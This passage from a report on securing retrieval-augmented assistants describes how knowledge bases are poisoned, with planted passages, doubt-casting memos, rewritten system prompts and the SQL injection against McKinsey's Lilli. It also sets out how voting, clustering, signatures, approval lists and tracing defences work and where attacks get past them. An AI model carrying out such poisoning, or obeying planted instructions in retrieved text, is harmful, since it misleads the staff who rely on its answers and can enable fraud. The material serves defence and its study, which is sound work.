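A company would need more than these rules, because its honest documents differ from Wikipedia articles. Its test of a filter should include repeated company rules, near-identical forms and genuine announcements that an old rule no longer applies. Otherwise the filter may flag far more honest text than expected, as one filter for ranking manipulation did on a new dataset. The test should also include single-document attacks, since several filters look only for groups of documents.

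Brackwell could run such a test on its own supplier emails and manual pages, but it would need a large sample. To be reasonably sure that a filter flags fewer than 1 in 1,200 unpoisoned passages, Brackwell would have to test it on about 3,600 of them with no false alarms.

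## Answering from evidence that may be corrupt

Every filter described so far lets some poisoned passages through or drops some clean ones. Other defences are designed to keep the few poisoned passages that reach the model from determining its answer.

### One answer per passage

In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the passages together, so one planted sentence about outdated guidance can change how it treats every other passage. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question from each passage separately and software then combines the answers. A planted passage can spoil the answer drawn from it but has no effect on the others.

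The idea of outvoting bad inputs is older than language models. *TriShieldRAG* uses a vote as the last of its three defences and traces the idea to Byzantine quorum systems, in which computers reach agreement even when some send false messages.

Suppose Brackwell's assistant retrieves ten passages for a question about changing bank details, and the model answers from each one separately. It answers eight times that the buyer should phone the number in the supplier record, and once that the buyer should phone the number in the request. The last passage covers something else, so the model replies "I don't know". The software picks the most common answer, which leads the runner-up by seven.

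### How large a lead is safe

Let $n_a$ be the number of votes for the winning answer and $n_b$ the number for any other answer. An attacker who alters one passage can take one vote from the winner and give it to the rival, which shrinks the lead by 2. After changes to at most $m$ passages, the new counts satisfy

$$n_a' - n_b' \;\ge\; (n_a - m) - (n_b + m) \;=\; (n_a - n_b) - 2m$$

The winner therefore stays ahead whenever its lead is greater than $2m$. In the worst case, Brackwell's vote changes like this:

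| Altered passages | Votes for the supplier record | Votes for the number in the request | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The correct answer still wins with three corrupt passages but not with four. Brackwell can only count the votes it has, some of which may already come from corrupt passages. But replacing up to $m$ corrupt passages with honest ones changes the lead by at most $2m$, so if the observed lead is above $2m$, honest passages would have produced the same winner.

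This guarantees a stable answer, but that answer can still be wrong. In the earlier example of an error that spread, all three retrieved passages gave the outdated 2021 rule, so a vote would have unanimously chosen it.

### What RobustRAG certifies

For each test question, Xiang and colleagues compute a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can push the quality of the answer below a certain level. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the whole system and can write anything in the planted passages.

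Most of them cover an attacker who can add passages but can't edit existing ones. Adding $m$ passages pushes the $m$ lowest-ranked ones out of the results, so the winning answer only needs a lead of more than $m$ votes among the passages that remain. In the example, if the two passages that didn't support the supplier record were ranked last, the answer would survive four planted passages instead of three. Editing is harder to defend against because the attacker can choose which votes to remove. When Xiang and colleagues allowed one edited passage instead of one added passage, the share of multiple-choice questions with a certified correct answer fell from 71% to 59% with Mistral-7B.

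Free text also makes votes hard to count, because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts how many answers contain each keyword and discards the rare ones. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages.

Suppose one of the ten passages is planted, and the software keeps keywords that occur in at least two answers. "Supplier record" occurs in eight answers from genuine passages, so the software keeps it whatever the attacker does. A word that occurs in no genuine answer can reach a count of only one, so the software drops it. If "email" occurs in one genuine answer, the attacker can raise its count to two and so controls whether the software keeps it. The certificate covers the question only if the final answer is correct both with and without "email".

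A second version sums the model's probabilities for each possible next word. One passage can add at most 1 to a word's total, which limits the attacker in a similar way.

The results below are for the keyword version with GPT-3.5 and ten passages. In the last two columns, one of the ten passages is planted. The multiple-choice row uses a plain vote.

| Task | No defence, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified | RobustRAG, measured under poisoning |
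|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice news questions | 80.4% | 76.4% | 69.6% | – |
| Short answers, news | 65.4% | 56.4% | 37.8% | 51.6% |
| Short answers, Natural Questions | 58.8% | 54.2% | 37.0% | 52.6% |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | 76.6 | 59.4 | 24.0 | 52.4 |

The certified accuracy is a minimum for any attack of this size, while the measured accuracy applies to one particular attack. Accuracy under a better attack would probably be between the two. The certified accuracy falls as the number of planted passages grows, and reaches zero when half of the ten passages are corrupt.

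The defence blocked the attacker's answers more reliably than it restored correct ones. On the short news questions, it cut the share of attacker-chosen answers from 31.6% to 4.6%, but accuracy was 51.6%, the same as for GPT-3.5 with no defence under the same attack. Against planted instructions, however, it raised accuracy from 10.2% to 52.6%.

### The cost on clean questions

With GPT-3.5, RobustRAG lost 4 to 9 percentage points on questions. It lost 17 points on biographies, because a list of keywords preserves little of a long text. The loss depends on the model and the questions, and Mistral-7B scored slightly higher on the short news questions with the defence (71%) than without it (69%).

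RobustRAG does worse on questions that need several passages. A Brackwell buyer might ask who must approve a large order from a new supplier, when one document lists the spending limits and another the rules for new suppliers. Neither passage contains the full answer, so the answer drawn from each is incomplete or "I don't know". The voting defence in *InceptionRAG* has the same weakness. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each.

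Putting several passages in each group helps the model but leaves fewer votes. On the short news questions, groups of three removed a 7-point loss for the version that combines probabilities. But ten passages make only four groups, so a plain vote could withstand at most one corrupt group.

Attack success rates don't show the errors that a defence introduces. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) keeps four matched answers for each question, so a reader can see these errors as well as the ones the defence prevented.

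Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG also takes 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to answer as ordinary RAG. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested a simpler vote over ten passages, which cut one attack's success rate from 57.5% to 31.4%. Adding keyword search and a reranker lowered the rate to 21.3%, but the combination took 11 times as long as the undefended system.

### Combining the evidence instead of the answers

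Later methods look for agreement among the passages and let the model read the agreeing ones together. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a second, smaller model. It processes the question alone, then the question with each passage, and records how each passage changes its internal numbers. The software subtracts the change common to all the passages, which mostly reflects their shared subject, and finds the centre of what remains using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others. A few extreme values barely move this point. The answering model gets the passages that fit the majority best, at most half of the total.

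Quan and colleagues compared it with RobustRAG, with one planted passage among ten. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B against PoisonedRAG:

| Defence | Natural Questions: correct without attack | Natural Questions: attack success | HotpotQA: correct without attack | HotpotQA: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 38% | 76% | 51% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 6% | 55% | 23% |
| RAGSentinel | 71% | 3% | 61% | 6% |

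RAGSentinel took about a third as long as RobustRAG, but it lost 15 points on clean HotpotQA questions, perhaps because it always drops at least half of the evidence.

Its proof is weaker than RobustRAG's because it assumes that the poisoned passages are a minority, that the clean ones lie close together in the smaller model's internal representations, and that every poisoned one lies far enough from them. Under these conditions, no poisoned passage reaches the answering model. Nobody can check the distances for a live question without already knowing which passages are poisoned.

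In tests, attackers who knew the method but couldn't query the smaller model did only slightly better than other attackers. Quan and colleagues leave open how well attackers would do if they could query it, which matters because the default model, BGE-M3, is free to download.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also looks for a majority, but among small sets of passages. Eight passages taken three at a time make 56 sets. If one passage is poisoned, 35 sets are clean, which is a majority. If two are poisoned, only 20 are clean, so the guarantee covers only one poisoned passage. The software picks a set near the centre of the majority and gives the model a weighted average of that set's embeddings. This took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 27 for RobustRAG on the same system.

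The certificate in PRA-RAG limits how far poison can move the combined embedding but does not limit how much it can change the answer. This matters for Brackwell because a wrong digit in a phone number hardly changes a passage's embedding.

### When corrupt passages are not a minority

All these guarantees require uncorrupted passages to outnumber corrupt ones, usually by a wide margin. An attacker who plants five passages in a system that retrieves five can break this condition for any question they can guess.

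Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Doubt*, planted five passages per question in this way. Four of them support the false answer, each in a different document style and with a different line of reasoning. The fifth casts doubt on the evidence for the true answer and then reports a cross-check that favours the false one. The researchers also limited how much wording any two passages shared. The table gives average attack success over three models on HotpotQA, with five passages retrieved:

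| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Divide and Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 91% |
| TrustRAG | 2% | 29% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2% | 26% |
| RAGuard | 6% | 64% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 93% | 92% |
| RobustRAG | 68% | 70% |

Varied writing got past the two cluster filters, TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG, much more often. In a separate test with one model, Chen and colleagues removed the limits on shared wording, and the attack's success rate against these two defences fell from 44% to 27%.

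RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG do not depend on the passages' style, so varying it hardly affected them. They had already failed against PoisonedRAG because nearly all of the five retrieved passages were planted. The proofs for both defenses cover only attackers who control a small share of the results, so they offer little assurance to a company that retrieves five passages and lets strangers add documents.

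Averaged across all the defences and both question sets, the attack succeeded 65% of the time with the doubting passage, compared with 57% when a fifth supporting passage was used instead. The doubting passage should help much less against a defence that uses voting, because the model never reads it alongside the evidence it is meant to discredit.

### When passages are not independent

The inequality holds even if one person wrote all the corrupt passages, but independence matters when a company decides how large $m$ could be. A thief who can send one email to Brackwell's invoice mailbox can send five, so one corrupt passage makes others more likely. If each passage instead had an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, four or more of ten would be corrupt in about two of every million questions.

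A single document can supply several votes if the retriever returns several of its passages. Counting one vote per document would help, and counting one vote per author would help more.

Copies made in good faith cause a similar problem. The checklist and the meeting notes both repeated the 2021 procedure, so they should not have counted as two more sources. Software can't easily distinguish copying from independent confirmation, because both produce passages that agree.

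The separate answers also come from a single model. If it misreads a common phrase in the purchasing manual, it may do so in every passage that contains the phrase.

### When only one document has the answer

Xiang and colleagues point out that a reliable answer is possible only if useful passages outnumber malicious ones. Otherwise, even a person who had only the passages couldn't tell which were right.

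If Brackwell's retriever returns ten passages and only section 7 of the manual answers the question about bank details, one passage votes and nine abstain. The correct answer leads by 1, which is not greater than $2m$ even for $m = 1$. One planted passage would tie the vote, and two would win it. RobustRAG's keyword count wouldn't help, because its threshold falls when few passages give an answer. With one genuine answer and one planted answer, it would keep the keywords from both.

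A rule needs at least $2m+1$ documents that agree, and none that disagree, to withstand $m$ edited passages, so withstanding five would take eleven. If outsiders can only add documents, and these displace only passages that had abstained, $m+1$ documents are enough. Six copies would then withstand five planted emails, as long as the retriever returns at least eleven passages. Brackwell would have to keep all six up to date.

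Tests with a single planted document fit this explanation. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), one document made the system give the attacker's answer on 43% of questions from Natural Questions, 39% from HotpotQA and 20% from MS MARCO, despite a RobustRAG-style defence. The planted document was far from a majority of the retrieved passages, but many of these questions probably had only one or two honest passages with the answer.

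### Giving some sources more weight

A vote can give more weight to passages that rank higher in the search results, as *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) does. Its contradiction filter, described earlier, compares the model's answers from each passage, ignoring any "I don't know", and keeps the largest group without contradictions. If two groups tie, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked passages. The model then reads the full text of that group, which preserves details that a keyword list loses. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 80.1 on biographies, close to the undefended system's 81.0 and far above RobustRAG's 61.2.

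The proof assumes that at most a fifth of the passages are corrupt and that the contradiction detector rarely makes mistakes. The guarantee holds with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of passages grows, so it is weaker for ten passages than for a hundred.

For longer result lists, the software draws random pairs of passages, with higher-ranked passages more likely to be drawn. When it draws 20 pairs from 50 passages, the settings give the top passage about a 99% chance of appearing at least once and the last passage about 2%. Mistral-7B's accuracy on news questions was 72% both without an attack and with the planted instruction in last place, but 54% with the instruction in first place.

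The method therefore depends on attackers failing to reach the top of the rankings. Shen and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable for web search, where companies have spent two decades fighting manipulated rankings. Brackwell's retriever has no such protection, and a planted passage that copies the question can easily rank first. In the original RobustRAG, Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on rankings or dates because attackers can manipulate both. Several researchers worked on both papers, and each choice makes sense for its setting.

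A company could instead base the weights on who is allowed to write a document. Suppose section 7 counts as 5 votes and a supplier's email as half a vote. Five planted emails then add up to 2.5, and section 7 wins. By the same arithmetic as before, the winner is safe if its lead exceeds twice the total weight of the passages an attacker could alter. Weights only count for passages that the retriever returns, so the software would also have to include section 7 whatever its rank. The weights also depend on sound permissions and a reliable record of each document's source. They would also make section 7 a more valuable target for a thief with a stolen password.

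### Declining to answer, and asking a person

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG let the model abstain on individual passages, but a company could also have the assistant decline to answer when the top answer's lead is too small. This would stop a thief with two planted passages from winning by 2 votes to 1.

Under a strict rule, the assistant would often decline to answer. RobustRAG with GPT-3.5 certified a correct answer to only 37% of questions in the Natural Questions benchmark against one planted passage. If the assistant sent the rest to staff, they would have to answer most questions themselves.

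It would also make the assistant easy to silence. Suppose Brackwell requires a lead above 6, enough to survive three corrupt passages. In the original vote the lead is 7, so the assistant answers. If somebody changes one honest passage to support the wrong answer, the lead drops to 5 and the assistant declines, even though the correct answer still has 7 votes to 2. This doesn't help a thief who wants a payment, but it may be enough for someone who wants to hide a complaint about their own work.

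Brackwell could therefore apply the rule only to questions where a wrong answer is expensive. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 questions staff ask each month concern changes to payment details. Sending the doubtful ones among those 40 to the purchasing manager would take little time. The manager should see the conflicting passages and their sources, not just the winning answer, and should check them against the approved manual. For a rule that appears in only one place, the assistant could skip the vote and show the buyer section 7 itself.

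## Permissions, provenance and the integrity of the platform

Nearly every attack described so far starts when someone writes something, such as a memo in a shared folder, an instruction in an email or a false row in a supplier table. Detectors examine the text after it arrives, and attackers can reword it to get past them. Rules about who may write apply regardless of wording, so in principle they should help against all of these attacks.

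Researchers have rarely tested this idea. Only four of the 56 defence studies that Xu and colleagues surveyed focus mainly on protecting the stored content.

### Who can still write

Strict write permissions would affect Brackwell's possible sources of false content very differently:

| Source of the false content | Effect of strict write permissions |
|---|---|
| A stranger's web page | Keeps it out, if Brackwell decides not to index the page |
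| A supplier's email | Keeps it out of the company rules, but Brackwell still has to read invoices |
| A dishonest employee, or a colleague's honest mistake | Little effect on documents that the person may edit |
| A thief with an employee's password | Little effect, because the software treats the thief as the employee |
| A flaw in the platform's software | None, because the attacker bypasses the permission check |

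Some attacks need no permissions beyond those required for ordinary business. A thief who lowers an invoice to the usual amount only needs to be able to send invoices, and a pre-filled link changes a user's question without altering the knowledge base.

Permissions on the assistant's own index are not enough either, because software copies most of the content from other sources, and anyone who can edit those sources can change what the index contains. *TriFleetRCA* (2026), a paper on an assistant for engineers who repair failing computer systems, describes an attacker who edits a wiki page of repair instructions without accessing the assistant's server. The next synchronisation copies the altered instructions into the knowledge base, and an engineer may follow them.

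### The break-in at McKinsey

Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant, works much like Brackwell's. According to the technology news site The Stack, it combines embedding search with keyword search, reranks the results and writes an answer with citations. On February 28, 2026, an AI agent run by the security start-up CodeWall got into Lilli's production database without using a password.

*How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how CodeWall's agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where programs send requests to Lilli, McKinsey's platform. Twenty-two accepted requests without a login, and one of these saved users' searches in the database. That endpoint was open to SQL injection, an old flaw that parameterised queries are meant to prevent.

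McKinsey's programmers had used such queries for only half of each request. A request consists of field names and values, for example a field called "search" with the value "steam valves". The software sent the value to the database separately, as it should, but copied the field name into the command. Error messages showed the agent how the command was built, and after fifteen attempts it received live data. CodeWall says the agent had full read and write access within two hours. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that this cost $20 in computing.

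CodeWall reported 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages from the knowledge base. It also found 95 sets of prompts and settings, covering 12 types of model. The prompts were in the same database, so an attacker could have rewritten them. CodeWall describes the passages as readable but does not say whether an attacker could have altered them.

No published account describes any poisoning. CodeWall says it only verified the flaws, and that an attacker could have rewritten the prompts. It reported the flaws on March 1, and McKinsey closed the unprotected endpoints the next day. McKinsey said its investigation, with an outside forensics firm, found "no evidence that client data or client confidential information were accessed" by CodeWall or anyone else unauthorised. According to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*,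 a person close to McKinsey said the firm stored the files separately and that they were "never at risk".

The size of the exposure is uncertain. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, an outside commentator distinguishes between records the agent could have reached, records it opened and records it copied. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and its totals may be row counts. McKinsey's statement and CodeWall's figures could both be true, because the statement is about what someone accessed and the figures are about what was within reach. The commentator also doubts that McKinsey's policy for outside security researchers covered a test on this database. Price says it did, and that McKinsey staff corrected his article before publication. If they did, a gross exaggeration is less likely, but CodeWall sells this kind of testing and had an interest in a dramatic story.

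Price also told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. An attacker with the same access could have bypassed every rule about who may edit a document. Protecting a knowledge base therefore includes ordinary software security, such as requiring a login at every endpoint.

### Why stored prompts need the same protection as code

A planted passage has to reach the top $k$ and then influence the model's answer, whereas a rewritten system prompt reaches the model with every question. Developers also train models to follow system prompts over retrieved text. Suppose Brackwell's prompt instructs the model to follow the purchasing manual when documents conflict. An attacker who replaced "the purchasing manual" with "the most recent message" would change the answers to many payment questions without adding a document, so a detector that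 examines passages would not catch the attack.

Companies usually protect their program code with peer review, version control and automatic tests before release. A prompt also determines how the system behaves, but it may exist only as a database row that an administrator can edit on a web page. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) recommends version history, integrity checks, access controls and audit trails for prompts.

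Brackwell could keep its prompts with its code and give the running assistant read-only access to them. An attacker who got into the assistant's database could then steal the prompts but not rewrite them. The software could also check each prompt against a stored hash, a short code that is calculated from the text and changes if anyone alters a single character. The same protection should cover the list of connected sources, the value of $k$ and any filter thresholds, since changing these can also change the answers.

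CodeWall claims that a modified prompt leaves no trace in the logs. The commentator calls this too absolute, because whether a trace remains depends on what the company records. A log would be most useful if it recorded the prompt version behind each answer and an intruder could not edit it. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes logs that combine the hashes of all records into one root hash, so that altering an old record changes the root. This exposes tampering only if the company keeps a copy of the root hash somewhere the intruder can't reach.

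### Permission to read, add and change

Restricting who can read documents protects confidential information, and restricting who can edit them protects the AI's answers. Companies often manage both kinds of permission in the same system. The review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes giving each role read and write permissions for particular documents or even single fields. It also notes that an attacker with few privileges can still hide instructions in a document that everyone can read.

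Read permissions can also affect answers, depending on when the software checks them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends checking before the search where possible. If the software checks afterwards, a confidential memo that the buyer may not see can take one of the three places in the results. Once the software removes it, the buyer's answer is based on only two passages.

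Write permission covers both adding documents and changing existing ones. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) describes a scheme for knowledge bases on offline devices in which one key is enough to add passages, but changing an existing passage requires signatures from several editors. Under such a rule, a thief with one purchasing manager's password could not rewrite section 7 of Brackwell's manual.

The thief could still add a memo that calls section 7 outdated, which is how CorruptRAG works. Brackwell would also have to limit who can add documents to the collection used to answer payment questions. The separate index suggested earlier for suppliers' texts would help too, if the assistant searched it only when asked about a particular supplier or invoice. This wouldn't make the emails safe to read, so the assistant would still need limits on what it can do while one is in its prompt.

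### What a signature proves

To sign a document digitally, an author uses a secret key to calculate a code from it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the document and that it has not changed since. *RAGShield* (2026), a defence for government documents, checks signatures at ingestion and blocks anything without a valid one. This stops outsiders from adding documents, but not an insider whose signature is valid.

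*Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) measured the damage an untrustworthy signer can do. The researchers used a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, with a knowledge base of 950 passages. They chose 30 questions that the model had answered correctly, then added 150 poisoned passages signed with the publisher's current key. Both programs that checked signatures accepted the update, as they should have. Correct answers fell from 30 to 0. The model gave the attacker's answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and got one wrong in another way. The attack was large, with about one poisoned passage for every six original ones, so the test doesn't show how few would have been enough.

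RAGShield's second defence compares a claim, such as a tax threshold, across several sources. Like the votes described earlier, this needs an honest majority, so it can't protect Brackwell's rule on bank details, which appears in only one place.

A signature on a passage also doesn't prove that the stored embedding belongs to it. *Signed but Steerable* points out that someone can sign a set of passages whose embeddings they chose in order to steer the search. The text of section 7 could be genuine while its embedding lay so far from any payment question that nobody retrieved it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* proposes signing the document's hash, its embedding, the time and the author together. This prevents anyone from swapping the embedding later, but not from supplying a false one at the start. Brackwell could avoid the problem by always calculating embeddings itself from text it has already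 checked.

### Approval before indexing

The clearest test of a list of approved documents comes from building regulations. He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, built an assistant on the UK government's guidance documents and wrote 150 questions with checkable answers, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. Without a defence, planting five passages per question made the assistant give the attacker's value for 33 of the 150.

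One defence dropped every retrieved passage whose document was not on a list of approved files and their hashes. This could reduce the attack success rate to zero with no measurable loss of accuracy on clean questions, although a variant that handled part of the search differently lost 32 points. Another defence, which checked each answer against the evidence it cited, also stopped the attacks, but mostly by refusing to answer. Every configuration that included it refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and accuracy on clean questions fell by up to 74 points. Tests of every combination showed that the defences interacted too strongly to say how much each one contributed.

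The list works because it ignores content, which is also its main weakness. It can't distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine amendment, so a person has to decide what goes on it. That decision matters because the assistant repeated invented amendment notices in all 18 answers where He tested them.

The filter also had a gap. The assistant used LightRAG, which searches passages and also builds a network of the things mentioned in the documents, with a short description of each. These descriptions do not record which document they came from. When He left a genuine amendment off the list, the filter withheld the amendment's passages, but its wording still reached the model through the descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where this could be measured. Poisoned text got through the same way. He recommends approving documents before indexing, because checking search results is too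 late once the software has built descriptions from a document. The results come from one system and 850 passages.

Approval takes time, so a company may want new documents to be searchable at once. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, measured a compromise in which new content is searchable immediately but disappears if it hasn't passed an automatic check by a deadline. When the checker fell behind, searches returned poisoned passages a median of 7 times, against 34 times without a deadline. Checking everything before making it searchable prevented this exposure but delayed honest content by 6.3 seconds instead of 3 milliseconds.

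Most companies can wait six seconds. A check by a person would take hours or days, which is tolerable for a purchasing manual but perhaps not for support tickets. The deadline only limits how long unchecked content stays visible. In the experiments, poisoned content that the checker wrongly approved stayed in the search results, and honest content that it wrongly rejected stayed out.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

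When a user reports a wrong answer, someone has to find the passage responsible, possibly among millions. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a system for doing this. It retrieves the top five passages for the question and the reported answer, then has a language model judge whether each passage would lead to that answer, whether or not the answer is true. It removes the passages that would lead to the answer and searches again, until it has found five that would not. In tests with three attacks on three sets of questions, it classified at least 97% of the passages correctly.

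The language model that judges the passages also reads any instructions hidden in them. Many of the same researchers later tested RAGForensics against more attacks. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, compared it with a new system, RAGOrigin. These are the results on Natural Questions:

| Attack | Poisoned passages that RAGForensics missed | Attack success after its clean-up | Attack success after RAGOrigin's clean-up |
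|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jamming | 61% | 68% | 0% |
| BadRAG | 79% | 78% | 0% |
| Phantom | 79% | 90% | 0% |
| AgentPoison | 80% | 93% | 0% |

RAGOrigin first determines how many search results to examine. Suppose a thief has planted five passages about bank details at Brackwell, where the retriever returns three passages. RAGOrigin takes the passages in groups of three, in order of rank, and has the model answer from each group. The first two groups contain planted passages and produce the wrong answer, while the third and fourth do not. RAGOrigin stops when half of the groups do not produce the wrong answer, in this case after four groups, and examines those 12 passages. Examining only the top three would have missed two planted passages, which would have moved into the top three once someone deleted the others.

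It then gives each passage $u$ a responsibility score:

$$RS(u) = \frac{\overline{ES}(u) + \overline{SC}(u) + \overline{GC}(u)}{3}$$

$ES$ is the passage's similarity to the question. $SC$ measures how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the passage, and $GC$ measures how well it can predict the reported wrong answer from the passage and the question. The bars mean that RAGOrigin has put the three measures on a common scale. RAGOrigin then splits the passages into two groups by score and identifies the higher-scoring group as responsible for the wrong answer. Because it uses the small model's probabilities instead of prompting it for a judgment, instructions hidden in a passage have less influence on the result.

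On the five main question sets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the legitimate passages it examined. It took about two seconds per report on a machine with eight powerful graphics processors. It still worked when users worded the question differently from how the attacker had.

Tracing would probably also help with honest mistakes, although both studies concentrate on attacks. RAGForensics checks whether a passage leads to the reported answer, so it should find Brackwell's 2021 procedure and the checklist copied from it, but it can't show who meant to deceive. It also provides a test for errors that come from the model itself. If the same wrong answer returns after the suspect passages are removed, the documents were not the cause.

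Both systems assume that users report honestly. If a thief reported the correct advice on bank details as wrong, RAGForensics would check which passages lead to that advice and pick out section 7. Brackwell should therefore have the document's owner review a traced passage, and never delete it automatically.

A trace also needs a record of what the model read, because the knowledge base may have changed since the answer and the system may have searched with different words from the user's. For this reason, *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) logs the exact text in each prompt. It then finds the sentence behind a wrong answer by hiding parts of the retrieved text and asking the model again. This would suit a manual page that is sound except for one false sentence, where deleting the whole passage would also remove correct rules.

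### Undoing the damage

Once an operator finds a poisoned passage, its provenance record shows what else came from the same source. Xu, Zhou and colleagues store the document, source, version and batch with every embedding, so an operator can withdraw one passage, one upload or everything from one account. If a thief has used a contractor's password, withdrawing a single memo would leave the thief's other documents in place, while withdrawing everything from the account would also remove the contractor's legitimate work. The researchers recommend the narrowest withdrawal that the evidence supports. The company also has to keep a list of withdrawn items and apply it whenever it restores a backup, or the restored system will contain the poisoned passages again.

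Version history makes it possible to restore section 7 after a thief has edited it, provided someone notices. An automatic check can help detect edits that bypass the normal process. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a system that uses a secret key to calculate a code from each public entry's text and embedding, and stores the code with the entry. If the code no longer matches, the system treats the entry as altered and rolls it back. This should detect changes an intruder makes directly in the database, as long as the key is stored elsewhere. It would not detect a thief's edits to the manual with a stolen password, because the software would calculate a valid code for the new text.

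Attackers can also misuse old versions. The 2021 procedure was genuine, so any signature on it would still be valid, and a thief could try to replace the current version with it. The scheme in *Signed but Steerable* guards against this with version numbers that can only increase and a public log of every release.

### What official guidance asks for

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*. The guidance covers data used to train or run AI systems, so it applies to supplier tables as well as documents. The agencies recommend buying or collecting data from reliable sources, recording its provenance, checking hashes, signing revisions and controlling access. They also recommend encryption, secure deletion and regular risk assessments.

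OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications, since replaced by a 2026 edition, has an entry on weaknesses in embeddings and the databases that store them. It recommends search that enforces permissions, accepting data only from trusted and verified sources, and detailed logs of what the system retrieves. Another entry covers attackers reading system prompts, but at Lilli the more serious possibility was that someone could rewrite them.

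The EU's AI Act is binding law, unlike the other two, but it covers fewer systems. Article 15 contains the duty mentioned earlier to guard against attacks on training data and inputs, and requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

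Brackwell's document assistant and invoice check are probably not high-risk, but software that ranks its job applicants would be. The article's cybersecurity rule also refers to "unauthorised third parties", which describes outsiders better than employees who misuse valid accounts. Providers would be wise to plan for both.

The experimental support for these demands varies:

| Demand | Who makes it | Evidence |
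|---|---|---|
| Accept documents only from approved sources | The agencies, OWASP | One controlled experiment, with good results |
| Sign documents and check their hashes | The agencies | Works against outsiders and later changes, fails when the signer is the attacker |
| Log what the system retrieves | OWASP, and the AI Act's general logging duty | Indirect, because successful tracing depends on such records |
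| Respect read permissions during search | OWASP | Sound reasoning about leaks, but no test here of its effect on wrong answers |
| Resist poisoned data and misleading inputs | AI Act | Partial defences exist, but the Act sets no measurable standard |

None of the experiments took place in a working organisation, where people share passwords, forget to remove former contractors and connect mailboxes without asking anyone. A company can run its own trial. Brackwell's IT department could invent a harmless fact, such as the name of a meeting room that doesn't exist, and send it in through the invoice mailbox, a support ticket and a contractor's account, with different wording each time. If the assistant later mentions the room, at least one of those routes is open. The department could then withdraw the documents and see how long mentions of the room remain in chat transcripts, meeting notes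 and other people's files.
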